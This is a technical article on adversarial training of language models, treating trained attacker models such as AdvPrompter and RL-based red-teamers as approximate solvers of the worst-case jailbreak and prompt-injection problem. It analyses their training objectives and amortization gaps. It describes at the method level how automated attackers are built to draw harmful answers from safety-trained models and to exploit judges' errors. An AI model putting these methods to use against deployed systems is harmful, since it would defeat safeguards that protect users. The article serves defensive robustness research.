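# Learned attacker models as approximate solvers of the worst-case problem in adversarial training

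## The worst-case problem inside adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model robust against inputs designed to make it fail. Developers attack their own model during training, collect the inputs that cause failures, and train the model to handle them correctly. The method began with image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network mistake one object for another. Developers of large language models now use it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out harmful answers the model would otherwise refuse. They also use it against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails, web pages or files that a model reads while working for a user.

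In its strict form, adversarial training trains a model to perform well on the worst input an adversary could choose. Finding that input is itself an optimization problem, which has to be solved again for every training example each time the model changes. For language models, the search is slow enough that many developers train a second model to write the attacks, then treat whatever it writes as the worst case. Those attacks may not be close to the worst case, and the value of the training depends on how close they are.

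### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the objective that most later work uses. Let $z$ be an image, $c$ its correct label, $\theta$ the parameters of the network, and $L$ a loss, meaning a number that is large when the network does badly. The adversary may add to the image any perturbation $\delta$ from a set $S$ of allowed changes. The objective is then

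$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,c)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta;\, z+\delta,\, c)\Big].$$

The inner problem is the attacker's task: with the network held fixed, find the allowed change to one image that gives the highest loss. The outer problem is to adjust $\theta$ to lower the average of these highest losses. The set $S$ of allowed changes is a modelling decision. Mądry and colleagues let every pixel change by at most a fixed amount, as a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". The formula is attractive because a small inner maximum for an image guarantees that no allowed change can fool the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee requires the true maximum, and a search that stops at a lower value makes the network look safer than it is.

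Pixel values are continuous, so image researchers could attack the inner problem with calculus. Their standard tool is projected gradient ascent (the literature usually says projected gradient descent, or PGD, because the algorithm descends on the negative of the loss). It starts from a random allowed perturbation and computes, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. It moves every pixel a small step in that direction, pulls any pixel that has gone past the limit back to the limit, and repeats:

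$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(\theta;\,z+\delta_t,\,c)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_S$ is the projection back into the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues used 40 such steps for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 7 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images, a procedure whose justification rests on Danskin's theorem, a classical result about the gradients of maxima.

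This procedure is not guaranteed to reach the highest point of the loss surface, which has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the climb from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The peaks they reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. This is good evidence that the climb gets about as high as any gradient method can, although, as they acknowledged, an isolated higher peak could still exist. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) reported less reassuring results in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. The number of steps that two standard attack algorithms took to reach their best values varied greatly between images and often exceeded the default cut-off. They warn that the outer update can be misleading if the inner solution falls well short of the maximum.

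The image experiments also show that a model trained with a bad inner solver can do very well against that solver's attacks and still be vulnerable to better ones. One attack saves computation by taking one large gradient step instead of many small ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on this attack's outputs with large perturbations allowed, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples the attack produced and showed no robustness against the multi-step version. Networks trained on the multi-step attack kept an accuracy of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks in the study.

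### From pixels to prompts

The two-level structure carries over to language models, but every ingredient changes. The model under training is the defender, with parameters $\theta$. An attack starts from a seed request $x$, a harmful request that the defender ought to refuse. The attacker turns it into a prompt $p$, which must come from an allowed set $P(x)$: prompts of bounded length that still ask for what $x$ asks for. The defender answers with a random response $y$, and a judge, usually another language model, gives that response a harm score $h(x,y)$ between 0 and 1. The loss of a prompt is its average score, and the worst-case loss $\Phi$ is the value of the inner maximization:

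$$\ell(\theta;x,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid p)}\big[h(x,y)\big],\qquad \Phi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{p\in P(x)}\ell(\theta;x,p)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid p)$ is the defender's distribution over responses to $p$. For a single seed request, $\Phi(\theta)$ is that request's maximum, without the average. A maximizer is a prompt that attains the maximum, and there may be several. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) defines the attacker's problem in almost the same way. A defender that refuses everything minimizes $\Phi$ but is useless, so practical methods add a term or a constraint that protects ordinary helpfulness.

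The allowed set, $P(x)$, is the least settled part. For images it is a simple bound on each pixel. For language, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that researchers almost always leave the attacker unbounded, and that it is unclear which successes should count. For example, a request to repeat a harmful text word for word produces harmful output but reveals no new weakness. Methods that do enforce a boundary tend to rely on another model as a classifier, so $P(x)$ is only as well defined as that classifier. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use a judge of faithfulness, and a prompt that has drifted from the seed request's meaning can never win a comparison against one that has not. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a softer version,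 in which the attacker earns extra reward for keeping the original intent.

Plain gradient ascent also stops working, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary) and no token lies a small step away from another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a request. Gradients can still suggest promising substitutions, but the attack has to run the defender on candidate prompts to see which ones help. The best-known method of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, scores 128 candidates at every step in the configuration that *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) uses. Rando and colleagues consider such optimization close to random search.

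Random responses further increase the compute needed, because one response is a poor estimate of the average. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) shows that the common practice of checking only the response from greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, overestimates robustness. Drawing more responses raised attack success rates by up to 37 percentage points at equal compute. The attack success rate is the share of seed requests, or of attempts, for which the judge scores the attack a success, and it can differ a lot from the loss. A prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in twenty has a loss of about 0.05, but someone who sends it a hundred times will almost certainly get a harmful answer.

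Harm has no formula, so an attack needs a judge to score it. For some years attacks instead maximized a proxy, the probability that the response opens with a phrase of agreement. In one example from Geisler and colleagues, an attack made a small Gemma model open that way more than 60% of the time, but the rest of the answer was harmless. When they maximized a judge's score instead, success against a Llama 3 model with a strong defence rose from 2% to 50%. But according to Rando and colleagues, many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, and attackers can fool the judge as well as the defender. Some prompts that maximize $\ell$ may therefore do so by exploiting the judge's errors.

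### What a fresh search costs

Per-prompt search solves the inner problem separately for each seed request. Strict adversarial training has to repeat this search as the defender changes, since the worst prompt for earlier parameters may be harmless against the current ones. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, estimated that a discrete attack typically takes more than 100,000 model calls and concluded that such attacks were unsuitable for adversarial training.

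Developers still tried adversarial training, using shortcuts to approximate the worst case. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) timed one early method, R2D2, which used a shortened discrete search. R2D2 needed 2,565 forward passes through the model for each adversarial example and 1,568 seconds for each batch update on one A100 graphics processor (GPU). At that pace, its 2,000 updates would take 36 days. The paper's alternative perturbs the embeddings, the vectors into which the model converts tokens. Embeddings are continuous, so the method can use gradients directly, and an update on a smaller batch took 3.2 seconds. However, a perturbed embedding generally corresponds to no text anybody could type, so the method solves a different inner problem and relies on the robustness carrying over to attacks made of text. Xhonneux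 and colleagues found that it largely did for jailbreaks. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tried embedding attacks against prompt injection and did not find them effective.

Chen and colleagues also supply the most useful recent figures for real text. They still describe adversarial training of language models as extremely compute-intensive, and estimate that the fastest gradient-based attacks take about one GPU-minute per sample. They used a search in which one commercial language model proposes injections and another scores the results, with 240 attempts for each of 19,157 training samples, or about 4.6 million in total. The run took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors for a model with 8 billion parameters, not counting fees for the commercial models. Per-prompt search during training is therefore now feasible, at least for a small defender and a single pass over a modest dataset. For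 a model with 27 billion parameters, they reused the injections found against the smaller one instead of repeating the search. Attack success under one adaptive search was 13.3%, compared with 93.7% for the previous best defence, although part of that difference comes from a new training loss.

### A trained attacker in place of the search

The other way to save computation is to train an attacker, a model with parameters $\phi$ that reads a seed request and writes prompts for it. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov et al., 2024) reported that its trained attacker took one to two seconds per prompt, while earlier searches took 20 minutes to several hours. The paper describes this as amortized optimization, meaning that the search computation is done in advance, during training, and shared across all later requests.

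Discrete text blocks gradients from the defender back to the attacker, so developers commonly turn to reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each attempt. Some of its vocabulary is unavoidable. A reward is a number that training tries to make large, here the judge's harm score. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs given an input, so attacker and defender are both policies, and $\pi_\phi(p\mid x)$ is the probability that the attacker writes $p$ for $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi')$ over outputs drawn from $\pi$; it is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $\pi$ favours outputs that $\pi'$ considers unlikely. In this notation the usual objective, which *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) sets out in an equivalent form, is

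$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell(\theta;x,p)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an ordinary pretrained language model, and the penalty, with weight $\beta$, keeps the prompts close to natural language.

The attacker's training objective differs from the inner maximization because it averages the loss over the attacker's prompts instead of taking the maximum, penalizes unusual text, and uses one set of parameters for every seed request. As long as the prompts stay inside $P(x)$, their average loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss $\Phi(\theta)$. A low attack success rate may therefore mean either a strong defender or a weak attacker. The saving is also not automatic, because an attacker trained against an old defender becomes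 less effective as the defender changes. Chen and colleagues chose search because they judged that keeping an attacker up to date by reinforcement learning is almost infeasible outside the largest companies.

A learned attacker may fall short of the true maximum, and the size of that shortfall partly determines how much the substitution weakens adversarial training. Part of any shortfall is the amortization gap, which arises because one shared model must handle every request instead of being optimized for each. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers whose weights stay frozen during an attack fail to elicit many target behaviours within practical budgets. It instead updates the attacker separately for each behaviour, which uses up some of the computation saved by sharing one model.

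It also matters how many exploits the attacker finds, where an exploit is a family of similar prompts that succeed for the same reason. According to *Active Attacks* (2025), maximizing reward alone pushes an attacker towards a few high-scoring exploits, and a defender can learn to block those few while others keep working.

Finally, training on the attacker's outputs may not lower $\Phi$. A training step that reduces the loss on the attacker's prompts can leave the loss at the true maximizer unchanged or raise it. This can happen even when the attacker's prompts come close to the maximum loss, because two prompts with nearly equal losses can require quite different changes to $\theta$.

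## An attacker model as a learned map from requests to prompts

Per-prompt search starts from scratch for every seed request, although the problems are similar. The defender and the judge stay the same, and a phrasing that gets past the defender on one request often works on others. Amortized optimization exploits these similarities by training a model on many related problems so that it can predict a solution to the next one without a new search. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the term to research on statistical inference. Reinforcement learning researchers arrived at the same idea separately. For example, a robot's control policy maps each situation directly to an action instead of solving for the best action every time.

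In one of Amos's demonstrations, on images of handwritten digits, a trained network was about 25,000 times faster than a standard optimizer that reached the same quality. However, the tutorial covers only continuous problems, because the methods for discrete ones such as text differ so much. Its advice therefore applies to prompts only by analogy.

Each seed request $x$ poses the inner maximization, and any maximizer is a solution:

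$$p^\star(x)\in\arg\max_{p\in P(x)}\ell(\theta;x,p).$$

An amortized attacker approximates the whole map from $x$ to $p^\star(x)$ with one set of parameters $\phi$. The true map changes with the defender's parameters $\theta$, which affect which prompts are worst. But the attacker takes only $x$ as input, not $\theta$, so it can adapt to a changed defender only through further training.

### Solved examples or the score itself

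One way to train the map is to start from solved examples. A developer runs a slow search on a set of seed requests, keeps the best prompt found for each, and trains the attacker to reproduce it:

$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log\pi_\phi(p^\star(x)\mid x)\big].$$

This is regression, and it needs no access to the defender once the examples exist. That helps when querying the defender takes a lot of compute, but the searches that produce the examples must be run first. Regression also measures how similar a prompt is to a stored one, not how much harm it causes. A prompt that differs from the stored one by a single word may fail completely, while a very different prompt may work just as well. Amos adds that regression can do poorly when a problem has several solutions. If the best answers to a numerical problem are −1 and 1, a model that minimizes squared error will predict 0, which may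 be useless. Language models are less prone to this because they can give each of two good prompts half the probability instead of averaging them.

The alternative is to train the attacker on the objective itself, without stored answers, by raising the average loss of its prompts. All prompts that reach the maximum loss then count as equally good. But training uses only local information, so the attacker can get stuck on prompts with a higher loss than similar prompts but a much lower loss than the worst case. Amos points out that objective-based training is ordinary gradient search if there is only one problem and the parameters are the solution itself. With many problems, the update that a search would apply to one solution instead changes parameters that all the problems share.

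According to Amos, amortization works best when the problems form a narrow family and the larger process can tolerate rough solutions, and it is typically less accurate than a dedicated solver. Harmful requests to a single defender are a fairly narrow family. The lower accuracy is more worrying, because adversarial training aims to use the worst-case prompt for each request.

### When the training cost pays off

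Let $C$ be the cost of training the attacker, $s$ the cost of searching for one request's prompt, and $g$ the cost of generating a prompt with the trained attacker. After $N$ requests, search has cost $Ns$ and the attacker $C+Ng$. The attacker is cheaper once

$$N>\frac{C}{s-g}.$$

Suppose training the attacker takes 90 GPU-hours, and each request then takes 1 GPU-minute, compared with 31 GPU-minutes for a search. The trained attacker saves half a GPU-hour per request, so the savings equal the training compute after 180 requests.

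The published figures for AdvPrompter, a trained attacker from 2024, are better than that. Paulus and colleagues trained it for about 16 hours on two A100 processors against a defender with 7 billion parameters. The searches they compared it with took a little over 20 minutes per request. If those searches ran on the same hardware, training AdvPrompter took less computation than searching on 50 requests, and the training set alone had 312.

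The formula assumes that search and the attacker produce equally good prompts. If the attacker needs several attempts to match one search, $g$ has to include all of them, along with the defender's responses and the judging. The formula also assumes a fixed defender. In adversarial training the defender changes, and each refresh of the attacker takes additional computation $R$. If the defender trains on $n$ requests between refreshes, amortization saves computation only when $R<n(s-g)$. Amos warns that learning the model often takes more computation than solving the original problems, and frequent refreshes make this more likely.

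### AdvPrompter: search, then imitate

AdvPrompter reads a seed request $x$ and writes a suffix $s$ to follow it. Paulus and colleagues describe its training as objective-based amortization. The objective does not use a judge's score. It uses the older proxy, the probability that the defender's reply begins with a phrase of agreement $a$, plus a term for readability:

$$J(\theta;x,s)=\sum_t \tfrac{1}{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x,s,a_{<t})+\lambda\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x).$$

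The weights $1/t$ put the most emphasis on the first few tokens of the reply, which strongly influence the rest. The attacker's goal is to make $J$ large on average over requests.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO found a working suffix when they trained on a single request, but it failed to produce an effective attacker for the full set. They thought this was probably because the attacker chooses from about 32,000 tokens at each position and very few suffixes succeed. The failure occurred in one set-up from 2024, and others have since trained attackers this way successfully.

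Their solution was to alternate between two steps, a search for each request and a regression onto the results:

$$s^\star(x)\approx\arg\max_s\big[J(\theta;x,s)+\lambda\log\pi_\phi(s\mid x)\big],\qquad \phi\leftarrow\arg\max_\phi\sum_x\log\pi_\phi(s^\star(x)\mid x).$$

During the search, the attacker proposes continuations, and the search ranks them using the defender's output probabilities. The extra term $\log\pi_\phi(s\mid x)$ favours suffixes that already have high probability under the attacker, which makes them easier to learn. It also determines which suffix the attacker learns to imitate when many would work. As the attacker's proposals improve, the search finds better examples for the next round. Early in training these searches did worse than AutoDAN, a slower established method, but later they matched or beat it. Each training step is therefore a regression, and alternating between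 search and training increases $J$ overall.

AdvPrompter gets feedback from one fixed defender during training and none afterwards. When Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned one such defender, the open chat model Vicuna-7b, to refuse 2,000 of AdvPrompter's prompts, the attacker's success on a single attempt fell from 43.3% to 0.9% on validation requests. After they resumed the attacker's training against fine-tuned defenders, it was roughly a third as effective as it had been against the original ones. Fine-tuning had made the defenders more robust, but much less so than tests with the earlier attacker had indicated.

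### A pretrained generator as the proposal

In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) skip attacker training altogether by using diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in masked tokens throughout a passage instead of writing strictly from left to right. These models learn the joint probability of prompts and responses, so given a harmful response $y^\star$, they can sample prompts that might plausibly have come before it.

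The generator serves as a ready-made proposal distribution, meaning a source of candidates for somebody else to test. Its only training objective was to model ordinary text. Its input is the target response, which a benchmark supplies for each harmful request, and it receives no information from the defender at any stage. Success then depends on a single number. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one sampled prompt has a loss of at least $\tau$ against the defender. The chance that at least one of $N$ independent samples does so is

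$$1-(1-\alpha)^N.$$

If $\alpha$ is only 0.1%, the 2,000 samples per request that the researchers drew will include a success about 86% of the time.

They also derive a lower bound on $\alpha$, using a reference distribution $q$ over prompts and responses. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the distance between the generator's prompts and those of $q$, and $\varepsilon_2$ the largest distance between the defender's responses and those of $q$. Both are total variation distances, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If $r_q(p)$ is the average harm score that prompt $p$ would get under $q$, then

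$$\alpha\ \ge\ q\big(r_q(p)\ge\tau+\varepsilon_2\mid y^\star\big)-\varepsilon_1.$$

When $q$ is ordinary internet text, both distances may be small for a model without safety training. A safety-trained defender, however, departs from ordinary text on the harmful prompts that matter, and once $\tau+\varepsilon_2$ exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing. The researchers reply that $q$ can be any distribution close to both models on the relevant prompts, even the defender's own. Using the defender's own distribution makes $\varepsilon_2$ zero but gives no reason to expect a small $\varepsilon_1$. The case for using the method on well-defended models therefore rests on experiments.

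The experimental results are impressive, but they depend heavily on how strictly success is defined. On three versions of Llama 3 with extra training against attacks, the method succeeded on 98%, 100% and 88% of requests, counting any harm score above 0.5 as a success. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, allowed 512 samples and required a score of 0.8. They measured success rates between 17% and 32% on the two of these models that both groups tested.

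Because the generator does not depend on the defender, the same samples work against many models without retraining. This is also a limitation for adversarial training, because the generator does not adjust as the defender learns to refuse these prompts and $\alpha$ shrinks. Lüdke and colleagues report that training on prompts from such a generator still substantially reduces the attack's success and improves robustness to a variety of other attacks.

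### Climbing the judge's score

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker on the judge's score itself. It avoids differentiating through the defender by using the identity

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\ell(\theta;x,p)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi}\big[(\ell(\theta;x,p)-b(x))\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(p\mid x)\big],$$

where $b(x)$ is any baseline that does not depend on the prompt. In practice the attacker writes several prompts for a request, the defender answers them, and the judge scores the answers. The update makes prompts that beat the baseline more likely and the others less likely.

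A common baseline is the average score within the group. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes such a loop. Each round takes $G$ attack goals, generates $K$ candidates for each, and scores all $G\times K$. Prompts are compared within a group because a score of 0.6 may be poor for an easy request and excellent for a hard one. But if every candidate for a request gets the same score, that request provides no training signal. Hu and colleagues note that hard requests usually have this problem when the judge gives only a yes or no, so they use graded scores that reward partial compliance.

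Limbach and colleagues have the same goal, a high expected judge score averaged over requests, but approach it through preference learning. They begin with a diffusion model like the one above, sample prompts, and form pairs in which $p^+$ drew a high-scoring response and $p^-$ a low-scoring one. Leaving out the conditioning on $x$, the attacker then minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(p^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(p^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p^-)}\right)\right],$$

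where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model. The loss falls when the attacker shifts probability from the worse prompt to the better one, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds it near the starting model. Each scored pair can serve for several updates, which saves queries to the defender. The procedure then repeats with new prompts from the improved attacker. Its input is a description of the harmful request. During training it gets feedback from the defender's text responses, but needs no access to the defender's internals.

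Limbach and colleagues trained their attacker on 60 requests and tested it on 40 others, so it had to work as a map rather than a store of good prompts. They also tested it on defenders it had not trained against. It transferred well between models of similar robustness but poorly between very different ones. Training against the target itself did not always give the best results. On GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model with an undisclosed content filter, an attacker trained against a Qwen model reached a 92.5% success rate, compared with 85.0% for one trained against GLM. The researchers suspect that the weaker Qwen model provided more frequent rewards to learn from. Human checks of the responses lowered the estimated success rates, but the Qwen-trained attacker still outperformed the untrained diffusion model.

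*RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains its attacker without the defender to save money. The reward comes from Llama Guard 4, a classifier that detects unsafe prompts, and increases as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. The attacker is used against the defender only at test time. It is therefore an amortized solver for a different problem, fooling the classifier, and its usefulness depends on whether prompts that do so also draw harmful answers from the defender.

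*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) gives the attacker an adversarial goal in plain language and trains it on 36,220 inputs, so that it can handle goals that were not in its training data. One version uses the model under attack as the judge. Amos's advice to keep the family of problems narrow suggests that training one attacker for many goals may reduce its accuracy on each.

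### Learned optimizers and universal prompts

Two other methods also reuse what they learn across examples, and it is easy to confuse them with amortized attackers. A learned optimizer still searches on every example, but a trained network chooses the steps. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, replaced the fixed step rule of projected gradient ascent on images with a small recurrent network $m_\phi$:

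$$(\delta_t,h_{t+1})=m_\phi(g_t,h_t),\qquad z_{t+1}=\Pi_S(z_t+\delta_t).$$

Here $z_t$ is the current altered image, $g_t$ the gradient of the classifier's loss at that image, $h_t$ a memory of earlier steps, and $\Pi_S$ the projection back to the allowed images. The network learns how to change the image at each step rather than what the final image should be, and it needs only 120 parameters. The network that an earlier method used to generate perturbations had almost 5,000 times as many.

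A learned optimizer receives fresh gradients from the current classifier at every step, so its attacks change as soon as the classifier does, whereas an amortized attacker keeps producing the same prompts until it is retrained. But the learned optimizer has to query the defender repeatedly for each example. Xiong and Hsieh mainly wanted to find better maxima, and a preliminary test on MNIST digits supported their motivation. Gradient ascent with an adaptive step size cut an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy from 87.33% to 86.09%. A classifier trained with the adaptive steps had 88.00% accuracy under the same attack.

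Many methods combine a learned guess with further search. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) gives a general form, in which a model predicts a starting point from the problem and an update rule improves it for $K$ steps. With $K=0$, only the prediction remains, as in a purely amortized attacker. Paulus and colleagues found that AutoDAN's search ran about ten times faster, with similar or better success, when AdvPrompter proposed the candidates. Hu and colleagues' Red-TTT is also a hybrid, since it starts each request from the shared model and discards its weight changes afterward.

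A universal prompt, by contrast, is a single string $s$ that an attacker attaches to every request. The search for it maximizes the average loss over requests, and the result cannot adapt to any of them. Writing $x\oplus s$ for the request with the string attached, the best achievable values follow an order:

$$\max_s\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(\theta;x,x\oplus s)\big]\ \le\ \sup_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell(\theta;x,p)\big]\ \le\ \Phi(\theta).$$

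The left inequality holds if the attacker model is flexible enough to attach the same string every time, and the right one holds if its prompts stay inside $P(x)$. The inequalities don't show how close training comes to these limits. An attacker that tailors its prompts can in principle outperform a fixed string, but training does not always achieve this. With one attempt per request, AdvPrompter succeeded on 33.4% of unseen requests to Vicuna-7b, while a universal string from AutoDAN succeeded on 63.2%. With ten attempts per request, AdvPrompter was slightly ahead, at 87.5% to 84.9%.

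## The amortization gap and its companions

A trained attacker can fall short of the worst case for several reasons. The distributions it can produce may be too restricted to include the best attack, one set of parameters may have to handle too many requests, or its training may be unfinished or out of date. Each problem has a different remedy, so it helps to measure them separately. Research on variational autoencoders, where the term "amortization gap" arose, provides a way to do this.

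### Gaps in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a model that learns to generate data such as images. It treats each image $v$ as coming from a short list of numbers $w$, called a latent code. A network called the decoder turns codes into images. Another network, the encoder, maps an image to a distribution $q(w\mid v)$ over the codes that might have produced it. The exact distribution, $p(w\mid v)$, is called the posterior and is usually infeasible to compute.

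Training aims to give real images a high log-probability, $\log p(v)$. That is also infeasible to compute, so both networks maximize a lower bound on it:

$$\mathcal{L}[q]=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(v,w)-\log q(w\mid v)\big]=\log p(v)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w\mid v)\,\|\,p(w\mid v)\big).$$

The distance between $\log p(v)$ and the bound is the inference gap, which is zero only when the encoder's distribution matches the posterior. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split this gap in two. Let $q^\star$ be the best distribution for one particular image among those the encoder is allowed to output, for example Gaussians with independent coordinates. Then

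$$\log p(v)-\mathcal{L}[q]=\underbrace{\log p(v)-\mathcal{L}[q^\star]}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^\star]-\mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

The approximation gap is the loss that would remain even with a distribution optimized separately for each image. The amortization gap is the additional loss from using one encoder to predict the distributions for all images.

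Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and a simplified CIFAR-10 with one bit per colour channel. They froze each trained decoder and optimized a separate distribution for each of 1,000 images, or 100 for CIFAR, until the bound stopped improving. They did this for encoders that output independent Gaussians and for encoders that use a flexible family, which passes Gaussian samples through learned transformations to produce more complicated distributions. The results below are in nats, the unit of log-probability for natural logarithms.

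| Dataset | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On MNIST the two gaps were about equal. On the harder datasets the amortization gap was the larger of the two, and on CIFAR it made up 72% of the inference gap for the Gaussian family and 96% for the flexible one. These figures may be slightly too low, because the per-image optimization can also fail to reach the best distribution.

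When Cremer and colleagues increased the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units and retrained, the amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats for the Gaussian family and from 4.66 to 3.76 for the flexible one. On MNIST it fell from 1.34 to 1.11 and from 1.41 to 0.75. They also fitted encoders with no hidden layers to a fixed MNIST decoder. With the Gaussian family, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats. Switching to the flexible family cut it to 13.10, although the approximation gap fell by only about 1 nat. The flexible family's extra parameters had mostly made up for the weak encoder, so a more expressive output can improve results even when it barely reduces the approximation gap it was designed to reduce.

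Extra capacity can make an encoder perform worse on new data. In a separate comparison on Fashion-MNIST, a larger encoder overfitted, and its model's bound on held-out images was well below that of a model with a flexible family, though the two models modelled the images about equally well. In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) restricted the encoder on purpose by adding noise to its inputs during training, so that similar images received similar distributions. On MNIST test images, this reduced the inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats and slightly improved the model's estimated log-probability. An attacker trained on a few hundred seed requests could overfit in the same way, and its gap on those requests would then understate its gap on new ones.

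The decoder also adapts to the encoder. The best Gaussian for each MNIST image was 1.43 nats short of the log-probability for a model trained with the Gaussian family, compared with 24.6 nats for a model trained with the flexible family. Training with Gaussians had evidently pushed the decoder towards posteriors that Gaussians fit well. This adaptation helps in a VAE because both networks maximize the same bound. In adversarial training, the two models have opposite objectives, and adaptation can make the gap larger.

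### The same split for attackers

Cremer and colleagues compared $q^\star$ with the encoder they had trained, so their amortization gap includes any loss from imperfect training. Shu and colleagues instead defined the gap using the best possible shared encoder. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), who study VAEs for drug development, treat imperfect training as a separate third term in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*. The three-term version suits attackers best because the defender keeps changing, which leaves the attacker's training out of date.

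Fix the defender's parameters $\theta$ and a seed request $x$. Let $\mathcal{Q}_x$ be the set of prompt distributions that the attacker could produce for $x$ if it had no other request to serve, all of them inside the allowed set $P(x)$. Let $A_x(\phi)$ be the expected loss of the attacker's prompts for $x$ when its parameters are $\phi$. Finally, let $\phi^\star$ be the parameters with the highest expected loss averaged over requests, and $\hat\phi$ the parameters that training actually produced. Then

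$$\max_{p\in P(x)}\ell(\theta;x,p)-A_x(\hat\phi)=\underbrace{\max_{p\in P(x)}\ell(\theta;x,p)-\sup_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_x}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}\,\ell(\theta;x,p)}_{\text{family gap}}$$
$$\qquad+\underbrace{\sup_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_x}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}\,\ell(\theta;x,p)-A_x(\phi^\star)}_{\text{amortization gap}}+\underbrace{A_x(\phi^\star)-A_x(\hat\phi)}_{\text{optimization gap}}.$$

The family gap is non-negative for every request, because an average over prompts cannot exceed the maximum. The amortization gap is also non-negative for every request, because the distribution that $\phi^\star$ gives for $x$ is a member of $\mathcal{Q}_x$. The optimization gap is non-negative on average, since $\phi^\star$ has the best average, but it can be negative for a single request, where the trained attacker may outperform $\phi^\star$. The sum of the amortization and optimization gaps is non-negative for every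 request.

A language model can put almost all its probability on one prompt, so the family gap can be close to zero when nothing discourages that. The usual KL penalty does discourage it. Suppose that for some request only one prompt works, with a loss of 0.9, and that the reference model writes it once in 1,000 attempts. The distribution with the best penalized score gives each prompt a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p\mid x)\,e^{\ell(\theta;x,p)/\beta}$. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, the attacker writes the working prompt 89% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.80. With $\beta=0.2$, it writes the prompt only 8% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.07. Doubling the penalty thus increases the shortfall from 0.10 to 0.83, even with perfect training and no sharing. (When training includes a penalty, the rules about signs apply to the penalized scores and may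 not hold for the losses alone.)

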